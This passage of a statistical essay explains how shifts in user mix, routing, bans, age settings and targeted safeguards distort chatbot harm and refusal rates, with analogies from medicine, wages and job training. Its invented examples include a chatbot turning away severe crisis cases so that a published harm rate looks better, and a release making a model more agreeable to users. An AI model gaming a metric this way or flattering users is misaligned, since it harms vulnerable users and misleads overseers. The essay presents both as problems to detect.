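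Claude's users have shifted in a similar direction over a shorter period. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports by Claude's maker on how people use its models, compares a sample of conversations from November 2025 with one from February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the consumer app, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Winter holidays in some countries caused part of the fall in coursework, which is a reason to compare a month with the same month a year earlier.

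Meanwhile, coding was moving from the consumer app to the API, the service through which software sends requests to the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the app and rose by 14% in the API. The same kind of shift raised the invented chatbot's rate from 5.6 to 7.6. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also increases the API's denominator by splitting one piece of work into many smaller calls.

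In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought emotional support more often. This difference is about twice the change between November and February. An operator that samples only on working days would therefore undercount the conversations in which a poor answer may do the most harm.

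Agents also change what a "message" represents. According to Anthropic, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. If bloggers move from chat to Claude Code, the denominator loses about a dozen mostly harmless messages per post. The June edition also uses a new sampling method and a new classifier for outputs, so its figures may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

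### What these studies leave out

Usage studies are good at showing who has arrived but much worse at showing who has left. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users and people who said they were under 18. These groups include some of the people most relevant to a safety report. If an analyst applies such exclusions on the day of the analysis, they also remove earlier messages from people who have since left. Older months then lose more of their misusers and unhappy users than recent months do, because those people have had longer to leave.

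The newest data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, also have gaps. They cover messages up to September 2026 but exclude business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use. That is acceptable for a study of individual subscribers, but a safety rate for the whole company requires an inventory of all its products. Otherwise, low-risk work that has moved to another product will appear to have stopped.

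### Practice, phrasing and unfamiliar prompts

Users may also get better at prompting. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, with Claude judging success. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, type of use and country.

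This fits the idea that people learn by practice, but it could also be that early adopters were more skilled from the start or that people who got poor results gave up. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and notes that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. Even if practice is the explanation, its effect on safety is uncertain, because it can help a nurse avoid a mistaken refusal or a fraudster get around a correct one.

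New users can also affect the rate by sending prompts unlike those in the model's training data, on which it may perform worse. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests this with a framework called LENS. It uses WildChat, a collection of about a million queries from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for their queries between April 2023 and May 2024.

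The researchers took the first message and reply from English conversations and sorted them by date, by type of user (how early someone joined and how often they wrote) and by location. They made 192 pairings of training and test prompts, in which the test prompts came from a later period, a different type of user or a different place. For each pairing, they compared a model trained on the mismatched prompts with an "oracle", a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both used the same base model and amount of training data. GPT-4o judged their answers to 100 test prompts. The researchers trained 81 models, one for each combination of three base models and 27 training sets.

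| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts (random samples: 0.96) | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

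Seegmiller and Preum report that the mismatched model lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons on average, which does not mean its performance dropped by 73%. When only the time period differed, the disadvantage was modest, with 44% of comparisons lost and 37% won, though it tended to grow as the training data got older. The time test was also less demanding, because both models trained on prompts from the early months and the oracle had access to later ones too.

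The result for types of user is harder to explain. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model did worse in almost every comparison. Better training data in one group can't explain this, because every pair of groups was compared in both directions. One possible explanation is that heavy users send the same template repeatedly. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, but an oracle could still have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. When the researchers read a sample by hand, they found several variations of one template.

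LENS measured which answer a judge preferred, not harm, and its models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It is reasonable evidence that a small specialised chatbot, such as one for a clinic, can get worse when a new type of patient arrives, but much weaker evidence about a large general-purpose model. Still, it means that arrivals can raise the rate within a stratum as well as change the stratum's size, so an operator should compare its current prompts with those it used for training.

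The hand-read sample also gives some idea of how phrasing changes. Later prompts tended to be longer and less casual than earlier ones, and to contain more explicit instructions about format.

### Departures that lower the rate without making anyone safer

When misusers leave, the operator's rate falls, but the misuse may continue elsewhere. In the earlier refusal example, the chatbot answered 2,000 of 20,000 harmful requests. Suppose 10,000 of those requests move to a rival system that refuses only half of them. The chatbot now answers 1,000 and the rival answers 5,000, so the total has tripled even though the first operator's count has halved. The operator cannot tell from its own logs whether someone whose account goes quiet after a refusal gave up or moved to another system.

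When harmed users leave, the overall rate of harm can fall even though the risk to each remaining user has risen. Suppose a product has 100,000 users, of whom 10% have a 20% monthly risk of serious harm and the rest have a 0.1% risk. Everyone who suffers serious harm stops using the product. In the second month, each remaining user's risk rises by a twentieth, to 21% in the high-risk group and 0.105% in the rest. The share of users seriously harmed still falls, from 2.09% to about 1.81%, because most of those who left were in the high-risk group.

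| | Users, month one | Harmed, month one | Users, month two | Harmed, month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,680 |
| Low-risk | 90,000 | 90 | 89,910 | 94 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,090 (2.09%) | 97,910 | 1,774 (1.81%) |

The aggregate rate falls 13%, from 2.09% to 1.81%, even though the product has become more dangerous for everyone who still uses it. Only about 2% of users left, but nearly all of them were high-risk. If nobody's risk had changed, the rate would have fallen to 1.73%, so everyone's risk would have to rise by about 21% before the aggregate rate increased.

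If each person's risk stayed constant and no new users joined, this effect would lower the monthly rate by 86%, to 0.29%, by the twelfth month without any safety work. Replacing the people who leave would make little difference at first. If 2,090 newcomers with the original mix of risks joined at the start of month two, that month's rate would be 1.82% instead of 1.81%.

The demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin explained in 1985 how a population's death rate can fall while each member's risk rises, because the frailest people die first and leave a hardier group behind. Epidemiologists call the same process depletion of susceptibles. The high-risk people may look like everyone else. In the example, an operator that couldn't tell the two groups apart would see only one large stratum with a falling rate.

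Depletion can also reverse a comparison between two products. Miguel Hernán warned in 2010 that depletion alone can change a hazard ratio over time. A hazard ratio compares the rates of an event in two groups among those who have not yet had it. Suppose a second product starts with the same mix of users but doubles everyone's risk, to 40% and 0.2% a month, and the risks stay constant in both products. In the first month its rate is twice as high, at 4.18% against 2.09%. By the fourth month it is slightly lower, at 1.14% against 1.17%, because more of its high-risk users have already been harmed and are no longer counted. Counting harm among all the original users gives the right comparison. After four months, 9.4% of the second product's original users have come to serious harm, compared with 6.3% of the first's.

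It is uncertain how strongly this affects chatbots. The numbers above are invented, and few harms would make every victim leave. Some harms may even increase use. A person who has become emotionally reliant on a chatbot might use it more, which would raise the rate per message. An operator can check by comparing how often people stop using the product in the month after a flagged conversation and in the month after an ordinary one on the same topic.

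### Evidence from wages

Wage statistics have the same problem. Average wages cover only people in work, and low-paid workers are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession, which pushes the average up. This helps explain why average real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) in the United States seemed for decades to move only a little with the business cycle, a pattern that economists developed theories to explain.

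Suppose 80 people earn $25 an hour and 20 earn $10, so the average is $22. In a recession, every wage falls by 4% and half of the low-paid workers lose their jobs. The average wage among those still employed rises to $22.40.

Solon, Barsky and Parker (1992), in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, avoided this by using a survey that followed the same people from year to year. They found that real wages rose much more in good times and fell much more in bad ones than the aggregate statistics suggested. They concluded that theories designed to explain why wages seemed to respond so weakly to the business cycle might be unnecessary. Research on more recent data has found a much smaller effect from workers entering and leaving, though some of the disagreement may come from how each study measures the business cycle. The size of a composition effect in one period is therefore a poor predictor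 of its size in another.

Following the same people is harder when the harm itself makes them leave. In the example of 100,000 users, everyone who came to serious harm in the first month then left. A comparison limited to people active in both months would therefore show the rate of serious harm rising from zero to 1.81%, although each person's risk had risen by only a twentieth. To avoid this, an operator needs to keep users in the records for the month they joined even after they leave, and to note when they left and, where possible, why.

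## Allow for the operator's own sorting of users and requests

Users come and go for their own reasons, but operators also sort them. An operator may send difficult conversations to a different model, put teenagers on a stricter setting, ban accounts, or give extra protection to people who seem to be in danger. These decisions can make people safer, but they also change which cases count towards which rate. Because operators usually sort by risk, the sorting can shift every published rate without changing anyone's risk.

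### Reclassification in cancer staging

Cancer doctors met this problem decades ago. They assign each cancer to a stage according to how far it has spread, and report survival for each stage. In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher among the later patients, overall and in each of the three main stages.

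The later patients had undergone new kinds of scan, which revealed secondary tumours that doctors would previously have missed. Patients with these tumours were therefore placed in a "bad" stage instead of a "good" one. They were sicker than the other patients in the good stage but healthier than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised average survival in both. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted the earlier and later patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not affect, survival was similar. The name comes from a joke attributed to the entertainer Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

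*A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon* (Stander and Stander, 2020) gives a later example in which the same 3,147 breast cancer patients were staged under two editions of the official rules. The totals in the last row follow from the other figures.

| Stage | Patients, old rules | Five-year survival | Patients, new rules | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 96.9% | 706 | 96.9% |
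| 2 | 1,553 | 82.9% | 1,230 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 531 | 50.6% | 854 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 357 | 14.4% | 357 | 12.6% |
| All | 3,147 | about 73% | 3,147 | about 73% |

The new rules moved 323 patients from stage 2 to stage 3. Their five-year survival works out at about 71%, which was below the average for stage 2 and above the average for stage 3, so both averages rose. Survival in stage 4 fell because 20 patients moved in from stage 3 and 20 moved out, and those who moved in had lower survival than those who moved out.

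Changing how an operator sorts users and requests can be an improvement worth making, even if it makes the old and new figures impossible to compare. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* similarly found that new staging rules moved 11.9% of patients to a different stage and artificially changed survival in the two early stages, but also predicted patients' outcomes better than the old rules.

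### Sending borderline conversations to another model

Suppose an operator runs a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The fast model handles 900,000 routine conversations, with 1 failure per 10,000, and 100,000 borderline ones, with 30 per 10,000. The reasoning model handles 50,000 severe conversations, with 100 failures per 10,000. The operator then sends the borderline conversations to the reasoning model, which also fails on 30 per 10,000 of them.

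| | Conversations before | Failures before | Per 10,000 | Conversations after | Failures after | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 1,000,000 | 390 | 3.9 | 900,000 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning model | 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 150,000 | 800 | 53 |
| Both | 1,050,000 | 890 | 8.5 | 1,050,000 | 890 | 8.5 |

The fast model's rate falls by about three-quarters and the reasoning model's by almost half, but 890 conversations still fail. For the fast model, the move is a departure of cases with an above-average rate. For the reasoning model, it's an arrival of cases with a below-average rate. Both rates therefore fall whenever

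$$R_{\text{fast}} < r_{\text{moved}} < R_{\text{reasoning}},$$

where $r_{\text{moved}}$ is the failure rate of the conversations that move. Here the numbers are 3.9, 30 and 100. Borderline cases will usually meet this condition, because people call a case borderline when it is riskier than the routine ones and milder than the severe ones.

The reasoning model might well be better or worse than the fast model at borderline conversations, and it would be hard to tell which from their separate rates.

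| Borderline failures per 10,000 on the reasoning model | Fast model's rate | Reasoning model's rate | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (better) | 1.0 | 47 | 790 |
| 30 (no change) | 1.0 | 53 | 890 |
| 40 (worse) | 1.0 | 60 | 990 |

Even in the last row, both rates are far below their old values. After the move, the risk in every conversation could rise by 85% and both models would still have lower rates than before, although failures would rise from 890 to about 1,650.

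The simplest check is the aggregate rate over both models. It should include conversations that the operator passes to a human or ends early, since leaving them out can also hide failures. A change in the mix of users and requests can still move this rate.

A total cannot show where risk changed. To find out, the operator can keep the old routing rule running in the background and record which model it would have chosen for each new conversation. In the example, the conversations the old rule would have sent to the fast model still fail at 3.9 per 10,000, and the others still fail at 100 per 10,000. Sorting by the old rule serves the same purpose as sorting lung cancer patients by symptoms.

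Stander and Stander propose a correction based on a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that a case in each old group ends up in each new one. The correction calculates an expected new result for each old group, weighted by where its members went. This helps when individual records are missing, but it can mislead if the analyst has only average rates for the new groups. Of the fast model's original conversations, 90% are now in a group with an average rate of 1.0, and 10% go to the reasoning model, where the average is 53. The weighted result is 6.2, up from 3.9, so these conversations would seem to have become 60% more dangerous. The mistake is to treat the borderline conversations as if they were as risky as the average conversation on the reasoning model.

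Totals can also mislead. In the lung cancer data, survival rose among the later patients as a whole. Moving patients between stages cannot raise overall survival, but earlier detection can, because survival is measured from diagnosis. If a scan finds a cancer two months before symptoms would have led to a diagnosis, a patient who would have died five months after diagnosis will die seven months after it, and will count as a six-month survivor without living any longer. Similarly, an operator might report the share of flagged users who reach a crisis within 30 days of their first flag. If a better classifier flags users ten days sooner, a crisis that would have come on day 25 will come on day 35 and will not be counted. Counting every crisis among all users in a calendar month avoids this problem.

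### Routing, age settings, bans and access tiers

Chatbot companies already route conversations by risk. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rates for individual models would be hard to compare before and after that change. OpenAI also reported a 65% fall in substandard responses about suicide and self-harm, which largely avoids this problem because it covers the company's models together. However, OpenAI was introducing both additional safeguards and an improved model at the time, so their effects can't be separated from this figure. OpenAI reported another 65% fall for psychosis and mania, which it credits to the update to GPT-5. To interpret that fall, a reader would need to know whether the kinds of conversation that reached GPT-5 changed at the same time.

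Age-based settings can have the same effect. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users come to harm on the adult setting and 20 in 10,000 on the teenage setting. The operator then introduces software that estimates age and moves teenagers who hadn't given their real age to the teenage setting. If 12 in 10,000 of these teenagers come to harm on either setting, moving them lowers both rates. If 30 in 10,000 do, the adult rate falls and the teenage rate rises. A journalist might then report that the stricter setting had made teenagers less safe. The operator can check by calculating a single rate for both settings combined, and by keeping the ages that users originally gave so that it can compare the same groups before and after the move.

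Banned users may return with new accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 100 harmful requests a month, and everyone else together sends 50,000. The operator bans 500 of the 1,000 accounts, which had been sending 50,000 harmful requests a month in total. If 300 of their owners open new accounts and carry on as before, the monthly total falls from 150,000 to 130,000. An operator that credited the ban with preventing all 50,000 would claim two and a half times the actual reduction of 20,000. The operator should report total harmful requests, including those from accounts it later banned, and estimate how many banned users return.

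Access tiers mainly affect refusal rates. Suppose an operator restricts its model's advanced cybersecurity skills to vetted professionals. Before the change, the public version receives a million benign requests a month. It wrongly refuses 40% of the 10,000 that come from security professionals and 1% of the rest, for an overall rate of 1.39%. When 8,000 of the professionals' requests move to the vetted tier, the public rate falls to 1.08%, even though the public version's classifier is no more accurate. If the vetted tier wrongly refuses 5% of its requests, mistaken refusals across both tiers fall from 13,900 to 11,100. Vetting has therefore reduced mistaken refusals overall, but the fall in the public rate is poor evidence of that reduction.

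A small tier also produces little evidence about rare misuse. If the operator finds no harmful use among 8,000 requests, the true rate could still be nearly 4 per 10,000 (when no events are seen, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of cases). A single misuse of advanced cyber skills may also do far more damage than a typical failure in the public version. The operator should therefore publish the number and severity of incidents in the vetted tier as well as a combined rate.

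### Safeguards for high-risk users

A *targeted safeguard* is a protection that an operator applies only to users or requests it judges high-risk. Consider a service with a million users, of whom 50,000 have a 4% monthly risk of serious harm and the rest 0.1%. The operator introduces a safeguard that halves the risk for the 50,000. In the last two columns, the other users' risk also rises to 0.15%, perhaps because the same release made the model more willing to agree with people.

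| | Users | Risk before | Harmed | Risk with safeguard | Harmed | Risk if others get worse | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Others | 950,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 0.1% | 950 | 0.15% | 1,425 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.295% | 2,950 | 0.195% | 1,950 | 0.243% | 2,425 |

The safeguard prevents 1,000 serious harms a month. But in the middle columns, the rate is 2% for users with the safeguard and 0.1% for users without it, so a direct comparison would make the protected users look 20 times worse off. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also predicts a bad outcome.

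With $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ again standing for a person's risk with and without the safeguard, the observed difference has two parts:

$$\underbrace{2.0 - 0.1}_{\text{observed difference}} = \underbrace{(2.0 - 4.0)}_{\text{effect on protected users}} + \underbrace{(4.0 - 0.1)}_{\text{difference in risk without the safeguard}}.$$

The middle term is the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ among protected users, a benefit of 2 percentage points. The last term is the gap in $Y(0)$ between protected and unprotected users, which at 3.9 points is large enough to hide the benefit completely.

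The aggregate rate has the opposite problem. In the last columns it falls from 0.295% to 0.243%, although 95% of users are worse off. Their risk could more than double from its original level, to 0.205%, before the aggregate returned to 0.295%. An operator that looked only at the aggregate would therefore have no reason to investigate. Fewer people come to harm overall, and some readers will think the trade-off worthwhile. But if the safeguard and the more agreeable model are separate changes, the operator can keep the safeguard and undo the other change, which would prevent another 475 serious harms a month.

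Real classifiers also miss some high-risk users, and changing the threshold for protection reclassifies people just as better scans do. Suppose the safeguard at first covers only 30,000 of the high-risk users, and everyone else keeps their original risk. The harm rate is 2% in the protected group and 0.18% in the unprotected group. The operator then lowers the threshold and covers another 10,000 high-risk users, along with 60,000 low-risk users whose risk it doesn't change. The protected group's rate falls by 57%, to 0.86%, and the unprotected group's rate falls to 0.14%, but the number of people harmed falls by only 8.5%, from 2,350 to 2,150.

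*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* raises the same concern about a standard that judges lung cancer surgery partly by how thoroughly surgeons examine lymph nodes. More thorough examination reclassifies some patients into later stages, which raises survival in both the earlier and later stages even if it helps nobody. The paper gives more weight to survival among all patients. A regulator that rewarded chatbot companies for finding more users in distress should likewise give more weight to harm among all users than to harm among those the company found.

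The operator should also group users by their risk before it decided whom to protect, and report the rate for each group. It can save a risk score for each user before the safeguard starts, then compare users in the same score band before and after. In the example, this would show the rate falling from 4% to 2% in the high-risk band and rising from 0.1% to 0.15% in the low-risk band. The score mustn't use anything the safeguard can change. If the safeguard calms a conversation, for instance, the later messages will look less risky, and a score that includes them will move some of the users the safeguard helped into the low-risk band.

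Score bands do not rule out other changes between the two periods, so the best evidence comes from randomly choosing who gets the safeguard first. With 2,000 high-risk users in each group for a month, we would expect about 80 serious harms without the safeguard and 40 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.15% among everyone else would take roughly 80,000 users in each group. Some operators will object to withholding a protection that probably works, which is a good reason to keep the test small or, when there aren't yet enough staff to offer the safeguard to everyone, to randomise the order in which people receive it.

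### How surgeons responded to published death rates

Publishing a rate can change how an organisation sorts people. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but statisticians can adjust only for what is in their records, and a surgeon may know that a patient is frailer than the records suggest. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of these "report cards", and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

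Dranove and colleagues looked for the same effect in the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. To avoid studying only patients whom surgeons had chosen, they also followed about 1.77 million heart attack patients, including those who had no surgery. Heart attack patients usually go to the nearest available hospital, so a surgeon's reluctance to operate has little effect on who is in this group.

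The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital in the previous year. After the report cards, these measures fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in the two states, relative to the rest of the country, but did not fall among heart attack patients. Heart attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery within a year, by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, depending on when the researchers assumed New York's report cards took effect. All of the increase was among healthier patients.

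Among the sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is less clear. Mortality rose by 0.82 points under one assumption about the starting date, but the change was not statistically significant under the other.

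Earlier studies of New York were much more favourable and found large improvements in the quality of care. These might have happened because some poorly rated hospitals changed their practices and some highly rated ones attracted more patients. Dranove and colleagues reply that the earlier studies considered only people who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more of the people who would once have had surgery die.

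The study also found some benefits from report cards. Patients became better matched to hospitals, with sicker heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. The study covers only the first few years of report cards and assumes that no other change in New York and Pennsylvania affected heart patients at the same time. The main results on treatment and health held when the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, though some became less certain.

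Later work suggests that report cards can cause both patient selection and better care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke found both when ratings were public. It argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients when ratings stay private. The blog also credits Dranove and colleagues with finding better quality, which is generous because their study found worse outcomes overall. The evidence of selection in these two states is strong, but it is much less clear whether public ratings do more good than harm in the long run.

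A chatbot company could respond to published rates in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people a month bring a crisis to its chatbot. Of these, 2,000 are in severe trouble and have a 5% risk of serious harm if the chatbot helps them, or 8% if it turns them away. The other 8,000 have a 1% risk.

| | People helped | Harmed among people helped | Harmed among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helps everyone | 10,000 | 180 (1.8%) | 180 (1.8%) |
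| Chatbot turns away severe cases | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) | 240 (2.4%) |

Turning away the severe cases raises the risk of harm by a third among everyone who asked for help, but it will appear to cut the risk by 44% if the company publishes the rate of harm only among people the chatbot helped. The denominator should therefore include everyone who brings a crisis to the chatbot, as Dranove and colleagues included heart attack patients who never had surgery. The company would need to find out what happened to the people it turned away, perhaps through a follow-up survey.

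### Job training under performance targets

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 rewarded American training centres partly for how many of their trainees found work and how much those trainees earned. These figures measure how trainees fare after training, which may have little to do with how much the training helped. A trainee who would earn $20,000 without training and $21,000 with it improves a centre's figures more than one whose pay would rise from $8,000 to $13,000, although the second gains five times as much.

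*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) studied how such targets affected the centres. The problem is usually called cream skimming. In this setting, as Heckman and colleagues explain elsewhere, it means choosing people who will raise the centre's measured performance. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviewed the research and concluded that performance systems had caused cream skimming but had not increased the average benefit of training. At one centre with two years of records on all applicants, however, case workers preferred the least employable.

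Cream skimming may also have done less damage than its critics feared. Heckman and colleagues used data from an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 training centres to compare the official measures with the effect of training. Trainees' employment and wages soon after the programme did not predict its long-run benefits, and in some cases better early results went with smaller benefits. But they found little sign that cream skimming made the programme less efficient, and it may have produced a small gain in efficiency. Choosing easily employable people wastes little money if they benefit from training about as much as others, but it still makes the centre's results useless as a measure of what the training achieved.

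The same distinction applies to a team that runs a chatbot safeguard. In the example with a million users, suppose managers judge the team by the rate of harm among the people it protects. The team could give the safeguard to 50,000 low-risk users and halve their risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. That rate is 40 times lower than the 2% among protected high-risk users, but the team would prevent only 25 serious harms a month instead of 1,000. Managers should instead estimate how many harms the safeguard prevents, which requires a randomised comparison with similar people who do not yet have it.

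### Why early trial sites can give misleading results

Even a good randomised trial can mislead if the places that host it are unusual. The job-training experiment illustrates the risk, since its organisers approached about 200 centres and only 16 eventually agreed. Better evidence comes from Opower, a company that works with electricity utilities to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of these reports at 58 utilities, with 8.6 million households.

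In the first ten trials, the reports cut electricity use by an average of 1.707%. Across all 111, the average was 1.31%. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the effect in the next 101, adjusting for factors such as house size and electric heating. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, an error of that size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

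The reports still worked, but the mix of utilities and households receiving them had changed. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas had tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with households that used a lot of electricity, which had more to cut, and later expanded to others. Profit-making utilities tended to join later and to see smaller effects.

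A trial result carries over to other places only if, after adjustment for the characteristics $X_i$ that researchers have measured, membership of the trial is unrelated to how much a person benefits:

$$D_i \perp \big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big) \mid X_i .$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 for people at the trial sites and 0 for people elsewhere, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". Random assignment within a site does not guarantee this independence. Allcott describes two 1990s trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates. The results were good and the operation became almost twice as common, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better treatment.

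For Opower, results from randomised trials at other sites were still a better guide than non-randomised estimates from the site in question, and Allcott does not conclude that researchers should give up on such trials. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, the non-randomised estimates were much more misleading than the first ten trials. It also made sense for the utilities to begin with the customers most likely to respond, since that gave them the largest savings for their money.

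An operator will often have similar reasons to test a new safeguard first where it is likely to work well, such as in English-speaking countries with well-staffed helplines. If the safeguard halves serious harm there, the operator shouldn't assume the same result in a country where the classifier misses more cases and the helpline is closed at night. It can choose some of the test sites at random from a list of all the places where it plans to use the safeguard. It should also publish results in the order the sites joined, because a steady decline in the safeguard's effect would suggest that the early sites were unusually favourable.

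The operator can combine this with a staggered rollout, in which places or users receive the safeguard in a random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Large rollouts can include this kind of testing. Knittel and Stolper (2024) studied 15 experimental waves of home energy reports at the utility Eversource, covering 902,581 customers. A chatbot operator that did the same would get a new estimate with each wave and could see whether the safeguard still worked for users unlike those in the first test.

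## Separate the change in mix from the change in risk

Saved risk scores and staggered rollouts help operators prepare for future changes, but operators often have to explain a change that has already happened. If they have counts of cases and harms for each stratum in both periods, they can calculate how much of the change in the aggregate rate came from changes in the mix and how much from changes in the stratum rates. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955, and demographers use it to compare the death rates of two populations with different age distributions.

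### Kitagawa's decomposition

Let 0 stand for January and 1 for July. Then

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{k1}-w_{k0})\,\frac{r_{k0}+r_{k1}}{2}}_{\text{mix effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (r_{k1}-r_{k0})\,\frac{w_{k0}+w_{k1}}{2}}_{\text{rate effect}} .$$

The *mix effect* is the change in each stratum's share times its average rate over the two periods. The *rate effect* is the change in each stratum's rate times its average share. Summed across strata, the two effects exactly equal the change in the aggregate rate. Here is the calculation for the invented chatbot, with rates per 10,000 conversations.

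| | Change in share | Average rate | Mix effect | Change in rate | Average share | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | +0.233 | 1.25 | +0.29 | +0.5 | 0.717 | +0.36 |
| Personal | −0.233 | 23 | −5.37 | +6 | 0.283 | +1.70 |
| Total | 0 | | −5.08 | | | +2.06 |

The shift towards technical conversations lowered the aggregate rate by 5.08, and higher rates within the strata raised it by 2.06. The net result is the fall of 3.02 that the operator reported.

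The formula uses averages because the answer otherwise depends on which change comes first. If the mix changes first, the mix effect is −4.43 and the rate effect is +1.42. If the rates change first, the mix effect is −5.72 and the rate effect is +2.70. Neither order is more correct, and Kitagawa's formula gives the midpoint for each effect. Some analysts instead use January's figures as the weights for both effects (−4.43 and +2.70) and report the remaining −1.28 as an interaction.

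*The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) deals with a similar problem, in which several groups contribute to the gap between a whole population and one part of it. With three groups, there are four ways to calculate each group's contribution, and a weighted average of the four makes the contributions add up to the gap. A safety team will face the same difficulty if it divides a change among topic, language and stratum rates. The demographer Prithwis Das Gupta extended Kitagawa's method to such cases in 1978.

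The formula for the mix effect multiplies each stratum's change in share by the stratum's own rate, which is never negative, so a growing stratum can never appear to lower the aggregate rate. This is why the table shows growth in technical conversations adding 0.29, even though these conversations are far safer than average. Subtracting the average of the two aggregate rates (7.09) from each stratum's average rate fixes this without changing the total, because the changes in share add up to zero. The growth in technical conversations then contributes −1.36 and the shrinking share of personal ones −3.71.

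A characteristic can be strongly related to harm and still explain none of the trend in harm rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may strongly predict who is poor in a regression, while changes in the population's racial composition may explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Personal conversations could be 20 times as risky as technical ones, but the mix effect would have been zero if their share had stayed at 40%.

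Operators that track a rate continuously can use Vaupel and Canudas Romo's version, from *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. Over a short interval, the mix effect is the covariance between each stratum's rate and how fast that stratum is growing. It is negative when the riskier kinds of use grow more slowly than the safer ones, even if all of them are growing.

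### Rates on a fixed mix

Many readers will find a standardised rate easier to follow than a decomposition. *Direct standardisation* applies each period's stratum rates to one fixed mix.

| | January's stratum rates | July's stratum rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's mix | 8.6 | 11.3 | +31% |
| July's mix | 4.2 | 5.6 | +34% |

The operator observed only the 8.6 and the 5.6, and the other two figures are calculated. Each row holds the mix constant. The differences along the rows are 2.70 and 1.42, which average to Kitagawa's rate effect of 2.06.

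January's mix is suitable for checking whether the product has become riskier for its original uses. July's mix is better for deciding what to do now, because it gives most weight to the chatbot's most common current uses. A regulator comparing several companies over several years needs a standard mix that isn't any one company's and stays the same in every report, just as health agencies use a standard population to compare death rates. The choice of mix matters more when stratum rates move in opposite directions, because the standardised rate can then rise with one mix and fall with another.

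*Indirect standardisation* compares the number of harms that occurred with the number expected at reference rates. At January's rates, July's 250 million technical conversations would have produced 25,000 harmful ones, and its 50 million personal conversations would have produced 100,000. July actually had 167,500 harmful conversations, 1.34 times the expected 125,000.

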